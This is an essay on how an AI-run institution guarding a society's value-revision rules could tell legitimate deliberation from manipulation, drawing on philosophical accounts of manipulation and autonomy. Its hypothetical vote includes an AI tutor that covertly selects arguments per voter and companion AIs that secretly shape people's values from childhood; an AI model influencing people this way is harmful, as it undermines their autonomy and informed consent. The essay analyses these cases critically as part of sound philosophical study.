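# Telling legitimate deliberation from manipulation when a society revises its values

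## What a guardian of value revision has to decide

*Value revision* is a collective decision to change the values or principles to which a society has committed itself, as when a people amends its constitution or a church votes to revise its doctrine. Most people think some ways of bringing about such a change are acceptable and others are not. A majority that adopts new values after years of open argument has changed its mind, but many would hesitate to say the same if it adopted them because somebody lied to it or threatened it.

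People have long disputed where legitimate deliberation ends and manipulation begins. The dispute becomes a practical problem once a society writes the distinction into a rule and has an institution enforce it. Here, a *guardian* is an institution, run wholly or partly by AI, that enforces a society's rules for changing its basic values. Courts and election commissions do some of this work today. AI-run guardians have only been proposed, but several writers on the long-run effects of AI take the idea seriously because such an institution might keep applying the same rule in the same way for a very long time.

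Four concepts are central here. *Rational persuasion* is influencing someone by offering reasons they can assess and accept or reject. *Coercion* is influencing someone by threats or force that leave them no acceptable alternative. *Manipulation* is influence that is neither of these and that people usually find objectionable. Philosophers dispute its exact definition, and the choice of definition matters a good deal. *Autonomy* is governing oneself by one's own values and decisions.

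### Fixing values and fixing a procedure

The main reason to be careful about who controls value revision is *lock-in*, a state in which some important feature of the future has become very unlikely to change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) say that a feature locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. They are especially concerned with global value lock-in, where many different values might have ended up guiding the powerful, but all powerful actors now hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

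The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in in terms of what is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid that wording because it depends on who has which options, which is hard to determine for beings designed to dislike certain changes. The philosopher William MacAskill adopts their definition for a similar reason in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research nonprofit Forethought. He notes that rulers may be able to change a society but never do so.

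As its authors concede, the definition does not separate a society that rashly fixes its current best guess in place from one that has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind but remains open to doing so. This omission matters little for forecasting the future, but a guardian's job is mostly to tell those two societies apart.

One way to guard against bad lock-in is to fix only how values may change. Finnveden and his co-authors think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. People who are very unsure what the future should look like could still want to secure good conditions for their descendants' deliberation. In a later note for Forethought, MacAskill recommends something close to this, which he calls "viatopia", a good intermediate state from which a society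 can go on working out where it wants to end up. He contrasts it with utopianism, which tries to describe the ideal end state and then aim for it.

Constitutional lawyers know both approaches. A *procedural rule* governs how values may be changed and leaves open which values to hold. The legal scholar Richard Albert reads the United States Constitution this way in *America's Amoral Constitution* (2021). On his reading, the Constitution allows a choice if the people making it followed the required procedure, whether or not the choice is morally right. He argues that this is both the source of the document's popular legitimacy and the greatest threat to the liberal democratic principles people associate with it. Albert's *Constitutional Handcuffs* (2017) describes provisions in other constitutions that put a principle or a moral value beyond ordinary amendment. It treats entrenchment as a matter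 of degree, from provisional to permanent.

A two-thirds threshold is about as procedural as a rule can be, since a clerk can check it by counting votes. A requirement that deliberation be "free and informed" also concerns how a society decides, not what it decides, but it can't be checked by counting. Somebody has to look at how people came to vote as they did and judge whether that process was free and informed enough.

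Committing to a fixed procedure doesn't entirely avoid lock-in either. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that protecting a few endorsed sources of change may require some of the same mechanisms as locking in particular values. If those mechanisms work, the procedure becomes very hard to change, and so does the guardian's interpretation of "free and informed".

### The AI-run institution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman sketch a design for a long-lived institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that such an institution is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

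The institution's goals are kept in stored minds because, on this view, writing preserves too little. Nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies raise. A founder with AGI could instead preserve an emulated human brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time learning a concept such as "preserving democracy" and discussing edge cases with the people who set up the institution. Error correction then keeps the copy exact. The simplest method is to run each part of a computation several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common output. The error rate falls exponentially as hardware increases, so a computation of *w* operations needs only on the order of *w* log *w* operations with this protection. Copies in many places protect the stored minds against anything short of a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate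 attack.

An exact copy's judgment can still change over time. A system that acts in the world has to learn, and if its values are not separate from the rest of its thinking, as human values seem not to be, learning may shift them. The proposed remedy is for the institution to restart a judge from its original state whenever an unclear case comes up, tell it what it needs to know and ask for a ruling. In high-stakes cases, the institution starts many copies, gives them the evidence and arguments in different orders and lets them compare their conclusions. MacAskill likens this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them directly, instead of relying on the Supreme Court, as the United States does now.

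Finnveden and his co-authors also favour central interpretation, at least for complex goals. Under this scheme, AI officials defer to one source on what the institution's goal means. Supervisors check whether each official predicts that source's rulings accurately and is motivated to follow them, which is simpler than having other systems check that each official's own understanding of the goal has not strayed. The institution can then devote substantial resources to getting the interpretation right, and an official who meets a strange case will ask the source. The obvious risk is a single point of failure, so they suggest several interpreting sources, which would settle their disagreements before anyone acted on a ruling.

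They are more confident about the storage than about whether the judges would remain stable. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate unwanted internal sources of drift, but grant that they cannot identify and exclude every source. The scheme also assumes a solution to the unsolved alignment problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

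Even if all of this works, a restarted judge still has to learn about the case. One restarted after two centuries must find out what has happened since, and that knowledge might change what it cares about. Two fair summaries of the same situation might also lead to different rulings. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore ask what counts as drift and what counts as a proper response to new information. They answer that it depends on the goal, and they propose some signs of drift that an institution could test for. They also admit that their methods for keeping out corruption can keep out changes that come from reflection and learning. An institution that feared drift enough could hold even an incoherent set of values steady by preventing philosophical progress.

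A guardian of value revision has to ask whether a change in values came from legitimate deliberation or manipulation, both for its own judges and for the citizens whose vote it is judging. A population that hears new arguments, lives through new events and comes out with different values has perhaps learned something and perhaps drifted. Comparing the new values with the old ones can't settle which, because almost any change looks like a loss by the old standard and may look like progress by the new one. The guardian has to examine how the change came about, which mostly means examining what people said and did to one another.

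### Where persuasion belongs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a division between deliberation and competition that would make this examination much easier if it held. Deliberation includes thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking and resolving disagreements, while competition includes making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. He hopes that AI could separate the two. In his example, Alice and Bob hand their rivalry over to AI systems that earn, bargain and defend on their behalf, while they work out what they value at their own pace and without the rivalry affecting the answer. A guardian in such a world could let in whatever belonged to deliberation and keep out whatever belonged to competition.

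Christiano says that persuasion often doesn't fit cleanly into either legitimate deliberation or manipulation. Deliberation needs persuasion because Alice and Bob cannot reconcile what they want without talking, each knows things the other does not, and part of evaluating a view is hearing the best case for it from somebody who takes it seriously. But talking also gives each of them a motive to filter what they say, to mislead, and to play on the other's fears and biases. It even gives them a reason to hurry, since whoever becomes smarter faster can manipulate the other. A person who would rather take things slowly may therefore hand over to an AI she does not yet trust.

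Christiano offers some partial remedies, such as long periods of separate deliberation or early agreements to refrain from certain kinds of manipulation, and he expects the result to be messy. People who deliberate separately don't learn from each other, and agreements against manipulation need someone to define it. Limits on persuasion would also disadvantage people who have money to spend on advertisements or whose positions sound best in a shouting match, and Christiano expects them to resist. A guardian's ruling on which kinds of influence are permissible would therefore shift power among the competing parties, even if the guardian had no preference about who won.

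### Six influences on one vote

A hypothetical society has a charter that ranks individual independence above communal duty. Voters can change the charter's values by a two-thirds vote "after free and informed deliberation", and an AI-run guardian certifies whether a vote meets that condition. They are now considering a proposal to rank the two values equally. Six influences bear on the vote.

- (A) A moving film shows real suffering. It adds no facts that voters did not already have.
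- (B) An AI tutor gives each voter sound arguments, which it selects and orders for that particular voter without saying so.
- (C) A religious revival, with fasting and song, brings many people round to the proposal. They joined it openly.
- (D) Neighbours drop friends who oppose the change.
- (E) Companion AIs, without disclosing it, have warmed people to the idea since childhood. These people now endorse the result.
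- (F) Somebody circulates a statistic in favour of the proposal, knowing it to be false.

Only F needs a false statement to have its full effect. B and E also have present-day parallels. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill observes that people already go to AI systems for political information, therapy and advice on how to act. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, he read many of the complaints and concluded that users mainly missed something that behaved like a friend. He would like AI systems to help people reflect on their own values, and he thinks it would be a mistake, for now, to have them promote a particular moral view. The tutor in B could appear to be doing either, depending on how it picks its arguments.

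The guardian has two tasks. It must classify influences, deciding whether what the film-maker, the tutor or the neighbours did was rational persuasion, manipulation, coercion or something else that the charter permits or forbids. It must also classify consent, deciding whether the voters' agreement was informed and free. These need separate judgements, because someone can tell a lie that nobody believes and that changes no votes, and a voter can be badly misinformed even if no one has tried to influence her. Agreement can also be *engineered consent*, obtained by first shaping the beliefs or preferences from which people agree. That shaping may have been finished years before the campaign, so nothing irregular need happen during the campaign itself.

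After judging which influences were legitimate, the guardian must still decide whether the society consented. Suppose 900,000 people vote and 612,000 of them (68 per cent) vote yes, but the guardian finds that the false statistic in F swung some of the yes votes. If it discards those votes, the proposal falls below the required two-thirds only if there are more than 36,000 of them. If it counts them as votes against, the proposal fails if there are more than 12,000. It might also annul the vote and order a new one. The phrase "free and informed deliberation" does not specify which of these the guardian should do.

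The proposal's content makes the guardian's decision harder, because the voters are deciding how much weight independence should have against the claims of other people, and the guardian has to decide whether they made that choice independently enough. Someone who thinks free people make up their minds apart from their neighbours and congregation will see C and D differently from someone who thinks people find out what they value by living with others. Their disagreement is also close to the question on the ballot.

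The thesis at issue is that a guardian with a purely procedural mandate takes sides on some of the values that the procedure was supposed to leave open. The argument is that enforcing a rule of free and informed deliberation requires the guardian to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and valid consent from coerced or engineered consent. These distinctions require a *substantive judgment*, one that depends on a contested view of what is good, rational or worth respecting, and in this case particularly on a view of what autonomy and rational agency are.

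## What makes an influence manipulative

According to Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025), philosophers began publishing papers on the meaning of manipulation only in the 1970s, and they still disagree about it. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Noggle defends one of the accounts the entry surveys, so the others he assesses are rivals to his own.

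In his running example, Irving wants Tonya to follow his plan instead of hers, and has already failed to persuade her with reasons. He might charm her, exaggerate his plan's advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, lead her to doubt her own judgment, or let her know that he will sulk. People call all of these manipulation, although they seem to work in different ways. Anyone defining manipulation has to find a feature that they share or explain why some of them don't belong.

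### Going around reason

The philosopher Lawrence Stern described manipulation as "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities". Cohen thinks this is the most popular way of distinguishing it from rational persuasion. Subliminal advertising, as commonly imagined, is the best case for the "bypassing" half. A message to drink Coke appears too briefly for the viewer to notice, and she buys one. Such advertising probably doesn't work nearly that well, but if it did, most people would call it manipulation, because the viewer's judgment would have played no part in what she did.

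Taken this literally, the definition leaves out too much. Tonya still deliberates when Irving charms her, nags her or makes her feel guilty, so none of these tactics would count as manipulation. The obvious fix is to say that manipulation brings non-rational influences into someone's deliberation but need not stop it.

That would count too many influences as manipulative. Cohen's examples are smiling at a clerk to get better service and dressing smartly for a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds graphic health warnings. A vivid picture of what smoking does may tell a smoker nothing new, but it isn't obviously manipulative. Moral argument often works similarly. For example, someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks us to imagine having done to us what we are about to do to someone else.

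A defender of the definition can reply that these critics separate reason from emotion too sharply. Fear can be part of understanding that something is dangerous, and in that case the warning engages the smoker's reason. This seems right, but it means that some emotional appeals are rational and others are manipulative. To tell them apart, which was the main purpose of the definition, we still need a standard for which emotions are fitting.

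The guardian would face this problem with the film in influence A. The suffering in the film is real, so some pity is surely appropriate. But supporters and opponents of the proposal will probably disagree about how much pity should count when a society decides whether communal duty ranks as high as individual independence.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits much of what worries people about technology. Sunstein opens *Manipulation* with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. They showed some users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words, to test whether this would change the emotions that users displayed.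 A user could hardly have noticed from her feed that somebody was trying to alter her mood, and she couldn't reflect critically on an influence she didn't know about, even though nobody had lied to her or threatened her.

Nagging is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as open. Some writers reply that it is the manipulator's intention that must be hidden, or at least deniable, but the teenager's intention is plain too. Micha Werner reports in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) that Susser and his co-authors classify open influence as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. Their reply is consistent, but it preserves the definition by excluding cases that many other writers treat as clear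 examples of manipulation.

To apply this account, a guardian has to decide what people could "easily" notice, which depends on how much attention and knowledge it expects of an ordinary voter. It also has to decide what people must be aware of for an influence to count as open. Most people at the revival in influence C know that the singing moves them, but few could explain how. If knowing that one is being influenced is enough, the revival is open. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that an influence is covert when the target does not know or understand how it works on her. By that standard, much music and oratory is hidden influence.

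### Nudges and framing

Much of the recent argument over hidden influence concerns *nudges*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's word for subtle, non-coercive influences that someone introduces to get people to make better choices. Suppose a surgeon thinks a patient should have an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive than that 10 per cent die. The two statements are equivalent and true, so the surgeon can influence the decision without saying anything false or leaving anything out.

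Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. Even if she gives both figures, one must come first. Similarly, a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. If some framing is unavoidable, they argue, choosing one on purpose isn't manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to the defence from inevitability with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. He takes the opportunity to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that clearly doesn't excuse this bump. The example shows that the defence fails as it stands, though it doesn't show that the surgeon is doing anything like what Jones did. Writers on nudging have looked for the psychological mechanisms that make a nudge manipulative but have not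 agreed on them.

A guardian would also have this problem in its own work. If it writes the ballot question, it has to choose some wording, and it may be able to predict which wording will produce more yes votes.

### Failing to track reasons

Several philosophers now say that manipulation interferes with how people respond to reasons. Jason Hanna describes at least some manipulation as the intentional use of non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. Massimo Renzo says the manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. He stresses that manipulators exploit a person's ability to reason and need not disable it.

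Moti Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is a process of influence that fails to track reasons. In one of his cases, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness until she relapses and loses the promotion. He tells no lies and hides nothing about his aim, but most of us would say he manipulated her. Gorin can explain why, since the man doesn't care whether she has any reason to drink.

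Gorin's account also covers the surgeon. If she believes the operation is best for the patient, her aim tracks reasons, because she would drop it if she changed her mind. But she picks the survival figure only because it works. Gorin calls this paternalistic manipulation. He even counts as manipulative some people who offer only sound arguments, such as someone who does so to win trust for a later lie. Hanna's definition seems to miss that case, because sound argument is a rational means.

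The job applicant in the smart suit is a difficult case for these accounts too. He chose the suit for its effect, and how he dresses on one day is poor evidence of what he is usually like. A defender could say that the suit does give the employer a reason, since it shows that the applicant takes the interview seriously. That is plausible, but it depends on what counts as a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main complaint is that these accounts are hard to evaluate until we know which kind of reason they involve, since reasons may be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, among other kinds.

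Suppose a voter supports the charter change mainly because the congregation she loves supports it. If loyalty to a community can be a reason to adopt a value, she may have responded well to her reasons. If only arguments about the merits of the proposal count, she was misled. The guardian can't choose between these descriptions without partly answering the ballot question.

In his account of when manipulation is wrong, Gorin considers an exception for people who are "relevantly unresponsive to reasons", because he thinks there may be nothing wrong with manipulating a severely intoxicated gunman into giving up his weapon. This exception makes sense for the gunman, but in a charter it would leave the guardian to decide which citizens are unresponsive to reasons.

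### Trickery, and whose ideals count

Noggle (1996) compares manipulation to deception. Just as a deceiver tries to give someone a false belief, a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the ideals for it. In this account, beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should fit what we believe we have reason to do, and emotions should draw our attention to what matters most.

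The usual illustration is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, and Jongepier and Klenk call his plot a paradigmatic case in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. Iago plants a handkerchief to make Othello believe his wife is unfaithful. The belief is false, and the jealousy it causes is unwarranted. The account also explains guilt trips, where someone tries to make another person feel guiltier than she has reason to.

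Claudia Mills says that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds a condition to Noggle's definition, which is that the target falls short in ways that are typically not in her own interest, or probably not in her interest in the present context.

Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, offers several counterexamples to the trickery account. In one, a terrible cook tells his wife to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. He isn't trying to give her a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. In another, a politician who cares nothing for the environment wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. The voters end up with reasonable beliefs, but Klenk thinks she manipulated them. A defender of the account could answer that the politician violated a norm of honesty. Klenk replies that this norm applies to the influencer, whereas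 the trickery account was about norms for the target's state of mind.

An even more important question for a guardian is whose ideals determine whether an influence is manipulative. Noggle argued in 1996 that the influencer's do. Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, and he doubted that there is an objective standard for such things. He also rejected the target's ideals, because an influencer who didn't know them couldn't know whether she was manipulating anyone. Using the influencer's own ideals preserves the parallel with lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false.

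This would be very convenient for a guardian. To judge the film, it would only have to find out whether the film-maker thought the film aroused more pity than the facts warranted. It wouldn't need its own view about how much pity is fitting.

A problem for Noggle's account is that sincere people can have terrible ideals. Noggle accepted that a racist who stirs up racial fear, and sincerely believes his listeners ought to feel it, is not acting manipulatively. Werner takes this further by imagining a racist school principal who talks down to a pupil from an oppressed group because he thinks fear and submission are the right states for her to be in. He also imagines Egon, who is convinced that other people's minds are in their ideal condition whenever they serve his interests. Egon lies and plays on people's emotions, but he never leads anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, so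 on Noggle's account he can never manipulate anybody.

Noggle might accept this result, since he says something similar about children who sulk because they believe they are entitled to attention. A guardian could hardly accept it, because it would then have to clear the most fanatical campaigners, provided they were sincere, and condemn more scrupulous ones who doubted their own methods. One could require that an influencer's beliefs about what is ideal for someone rest on a real effort to see things from that person's position. Werner argues that Noggle can't add a plausible requirement of this kind and still hold that it doesn't matter whether the influencer's beliefs are valid.

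Hanna prefers objective ideals, which handle Egon's case easily but require the guardian to know which emotions are really appropriate and which considerations are really relevant. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose ideals matter, so studying how people use the word "manipulation" probably won't settle the question.

### Pressure

In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discussed a physician who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with the physician. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King placed such cases between persuasion and coercion and called them manipulation. Marcia Baron has also discussed forms of manipulation that seem to consist of pressure.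 The idea that manipulation is pressure fits nagging and emotional blackmail well.

Most writers who describe manipulation as pressure say only that pressure is one form of it, so Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him, isn't a counterexample to their view. Joel Rudinow had already combined trickery and pressure in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. But his definition doesn't explain why the two should be the same kind of thing. Baron suggests that manipulativeness is a vice of trying to influence people too much or in the wrong ways. That might unite them, but it would also seem to include someone who is merely tiresome, such as a person who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop.

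Nobody would call plenty of pressure manipulative, such as a customer telling a shopkeeper that she will shop elsewhere unless the service improves. Rudinow's version counts this as manipulation only if she exploits some weakness of his, so applying it requires knowing what counts as a weakness. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist. Applying their test requires deciding how much pressure a rational person should be able to withstand.

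The neighbours in influence D show how hard this can be. If friendship properly depends on shared values, neighbours who drop a friend over the vote are only acting on a disagreement, as they are free to do. But if people should be able to vote as they like without losing friends, the neighbours are imposing a penalty. The guardian can find out exactly what the neighbours did and still not know which description is right.

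### Mistakes and negligence

Noggle has since tried to explain trickery and pressure together. In a 2025 book, he argues that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while pressure induces an *akratic* choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgment. A parent makes this second kind of mistake if she buys her son a phone to stop the nagging even though she thinks it would be bad for him. A forthcoming article in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) discusses the theory's main elements.

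Pressure probably does not always work through weakness of will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that Cohen has challenged this part of the account. Klenk's bad cook seems to be a difficult case. If he really would hurt himself, his wife may judge, perhaps correctly, that eating the lunch is best. Noggle could say that she has given in against her considered view about how to handle such threats, but the example does not require her to have one.

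A guardian's larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a mistake when people are choosing their basic values. It can check a statistic, but it has no similar way to check whether a voter who comes to rank duty as high as independence has made an error. It may be tempted to infer manipulation from a result it finds strange. The writer Sarah Skwire accused the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of something similar. She argues that they call various sales practices manipulative because they can't believe consumers would otherwise make such choices, and that this shows contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves.

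Klenk thinks his rivals have looked for the wrong kind of intention. He takes manipulation to be negligent influence. Someone manipulates when she doesn't choose her method of influence for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. The politician with the good environmental arguments qualifies because she would have used anything that won votes. A cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that students eat more salad also qualifies, even though he doesn't want them to reason badly, because he doesn't choose the arrangement to show them why salad is better.

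The account also allows for manipulation without any plan to lead people astray. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty, though not consciously. The issue is sharper with software, which may not have intentions in the human sense. An algorithm might test many versions of a website and keep whichever gets the most people to vote for a certain candidate. Klenk can still ask whether anything in the algorithm's design made it favour methods that show people reasons.

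A guardian could investigate this. In influence B, it would ask whether the AI tutor chose arguments because they helped voters see what was at stake or because they were likely to persuade them. The tutor's designers might have relevant records.

Smiles and smart clothes are a problem here too, since few people choose them to reveal reasons. One could reply that we are negligent only where we owe people some care, and that we owe the clerk no such care when we smile at him. But the guardian would then need to know when care is owed, and it would still need to know what a reason is. A preacher may sincerely believe that fasting and song help people see truths they were too distracted to notice. If she is right, she chose a method that reveals reasons, and if she is wrong, she may have been careless or merely mistaken.

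### Doing without a definition

Perhaps nobody has found a definition of manipulation because none exists. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word is connected to several features, including deceptiveness, pressure and the inhibition of rational deliberation, none of which is necessary or sufficient. In *Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, whose criteria can apply in different combinations although none is indispensable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several of his features, such as exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having effects that the target doesn't want. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine connects them. Influences can have more or fewer of these features, and many of the features come in degrees, so there is no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence.

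The many counterexamples to stricter definitions are decent evidence for this view. They don't prove it, since someone may still find a good definition, and Noggle thinks we should be reluctant to give up on a common element. Still, the view is probably the best description of how people use the word.

Cohen's theory is less helpful to an institution that has to certify a vote or refuse to. It doesn't supply a cut-off, so the guardian would need to decide how much each feature weighs and how much manipulation is too much. Barnhill's chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's edited volume offers more practical advice. She suggests that philosophers worry less about definitions and ask what concern people are expressing when they call an influence manipulative, and whether that form of influence is in fact problematic. Sunstein likewise thinks an approximate definition is enough for the legal right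 he proposes against some forms of manipulation. A guardian could follow this advice and stop using the word "manipulative", but it would still have to judge whether the film's appeal to pity, or the tutor's silence about how it chose its arguments, was objectionable.

### The six influences under four accounts

Which influences on the hypothetical charter vote count as manipulative depends on the definition. The table applies four of the accounts to the six influences. For the trickery account, it uses the influencer's own ideals as the standard, as Noggle did in 1996.

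| Influence | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Moving film | No | Only if the film-maker thinks the pity excessive | No | Depends on why the film-maker chose the scenes |
| B. AI tutor | Yes, unless voters could easily find out how it selects | Only if those behind it think the selection misleading | No | Depends on what the tutor selects for |
| C. Religious revival | No, if knowing of the influence is enough | Only if the preachers think the fervour misplaced | Perhaps, if leaving is costly | Depends on whether they chose fasting and song to reveal reasons |
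| D. Neighbours | No | No | Yes, if dropping a friend is a penalty | Probably |
| E. Companion AIs | Yes | Only if those behind them think the warmth unfounded | No | Probably |
| F. False statistic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

An influence marked "no" in the pressure column may still be manipulative, because most writers who count pressure as manipulation accept that there are other kinds. The false statistic is the only influence that gets the same answer in all the other columns without further conditions. The disagreement over the companion AIs could matter most to the result, because they may have shaped the views of a large part of the electorate. If their makers sincerely thought the warmth was deserved, they count as manipulators under the hidden-influence account, which applies whatever they believed, but not under the trickery account.

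### Could a neutral sense of the word help?

A *moralized definition* can be applied only by first judging what is right or wrong. A simple example is defining manipulation as "wrongful influence other than coercion". Few philosophers like this approach. If "manipulated" just means "wrongly influenced", a guardian that annuls a vote because of manipulation has called the influence wrong without explaining why.

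Allen Wood makes roughly this argument in a 2014 chapter. He compares such definitions to defining murder as wrongful homicide. Moral argument, he says, should identify objective facts that give us good reasons to condemn or approve something. He therefore thinks we should use words like "coercion" and "manipulation" in a non-moralized sense that refers to those facts. We can then establish that manipulation occurred and argue separately about whether it was wrong.

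There are also cases in which manipulation does not seem wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. Most people would think Irving was justified. If manipulation were wrong by definition, we would have to say that Irving did wrong or that he never manipulated her, and both seem mistaken.

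People usually say "manipulation" to criticise, and a fully neutral sense of the word loses that. Some psychologists use it almost as a synonym for influence. Cohen's sense is narrower, but he still counts many innocent ways of easing social awkwardness as manipulation and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. An intermediate option is to define manipulation by a feature such as deception, which we have independent grounds for disliking, without making wrongness part of the definition.

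Wood's division between facts and verdicts could let a guardian report the facts and leave the moral argument to the citizens. But the guardian must also certify the vote, so the charter would need a rule about which manipulation makes deliberation unfree or uninformed. If the charter defined manipulation as broadly as Cohen does, certification would depend almost entirely on this rule. He describes how professionals choose a leader's wording, intonation and backdrop for their psychological effect, and if that were enough to disqualify a vote, few votes could be certified.

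A definition can also avoid moral terms and still depend on a substantive judgment. The accounts by Noggle (1996), Hanna and Renzo don't mention wrongness, but applying them with objective standards requires knowing which emotions fit a situation or which reasons a person has. People who disagree about values often disagree about these judgments too, even though they concern rationality rather than right and wrong. Wood's argument is a good reason to keep the moral verdict out of the definition, but it doesn't show that what remains will be facts everyone can accept.

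Defining manipulation as hidden influence comes closest to what Wood wants, since what voters knew and could have found out is mostly a matter of fact. A charter could prohibit hidden influence in campaigns over basic values and define adequate disclosure, leaving the guardian much less to decide. The guardian would rule against the AI tutor even if all the tutor's arguments were sound, and it could not rule against the neighbours unless another rule covered them. A society might reasonably accept both results, but its founders would have to decide in advance that secrecy matters more than social pressure.

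## What makes a person's values their own

Even if a charter banned hidden influence, the guardian would still have to judge whether the voters agreed freely, and for that it needs some view of when people's values are their own. In one sense, any value a person holds is her own, even one that a hypnotist gave her. A theory of autonomy has to explain in what further sense some of her values are her own and others aren't.

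On a *procedural account*, values are a person's own if she formed or endorsed them in the right way, whatever their content. On a *substantive account*, autonomy also requires certain values, abilities or social conditions. According to Natalie Stoljar's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised 2024), procedural accounts have dominated the debate since the 1970s.

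A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of theory affects whether a person's values count as their own. Leah grows up in a strict religious community whose elders decide where women work and whom they marry. For two years she secretly reads books from outside. She knows where each of her doubts came from and does not object to how they arose. At nineteen she has come to value running her own life, and she leaves, divided between wanting to act on her desire to go and wanting to be rid of it.

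At thirty-one she changes her mind again. She now believes obedience is the better life and goes back without reservation. In the year before she returned, her cousins wrote to her every week. She took the letters for ordinary affection, but the elders had planned them to exploit her loneliness, and she would have stopped reading if she had known.

### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts by observing that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A *second-order volition* is a desire that a particular first-order desire move us to act. Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a "wanton", because it acts on its strongest desire and doesn't care which one that is.

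Frankfurt illustrates this with drug addicts. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he gives in, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. A willing addict has the same irresistible craving but is delighted with it. If it faded, he would try to bring it back. His will isn't free, since he would take the drug even if he wanted to resist the craving, but Frankfurt thinks he has made this will his own.

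Frankfurt was writing about free will, and later philosophers adapted his idea to autonomy. By his standard, Leah's departure was not her own, but her return was, because she wholeheartedly wanted the desire that moved her to return. Someone with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires may have no second-order volition, and Frankfurt describes such a person as a helpless bystander to the forces that move her.

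The elders' plan does not change this verdict. Frankfurt accepts results of this kind. In a footnote, he supposes that someone deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction, and he concludes that both that person and the addict may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug.

If a first-order desire is mine because I have a second-order desire in its favour, we can ask what makes the second-order desire mine. Appealing to a third-order desire only raises the question again. Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment ends the series, because a person who has made one has decided that no further question remains. Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, found this arbitrary. He argued that second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them special authority. If the commitment makes a desire mine,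 the hierarchy of desires does little to explain why it is mine.

Watson instead distinguishes wanting from valuing. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath doesn't value the child's death to any degree. Upbringing can also leave people with desires they don't value. In one of Watson's examples, a person recoils from divorce purely out of habit, although he sees no justification for staying married.

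Leah's reluctance to leave at nineteen may have been a habit of this kind. If her considered judgment was that she should go, leaving expressed her values, and Watson's theory gives the opposite answer to Frankfurt's. But Watson's distinction is less useful when a person's upbringing has shaped their judgment as well as their habits.

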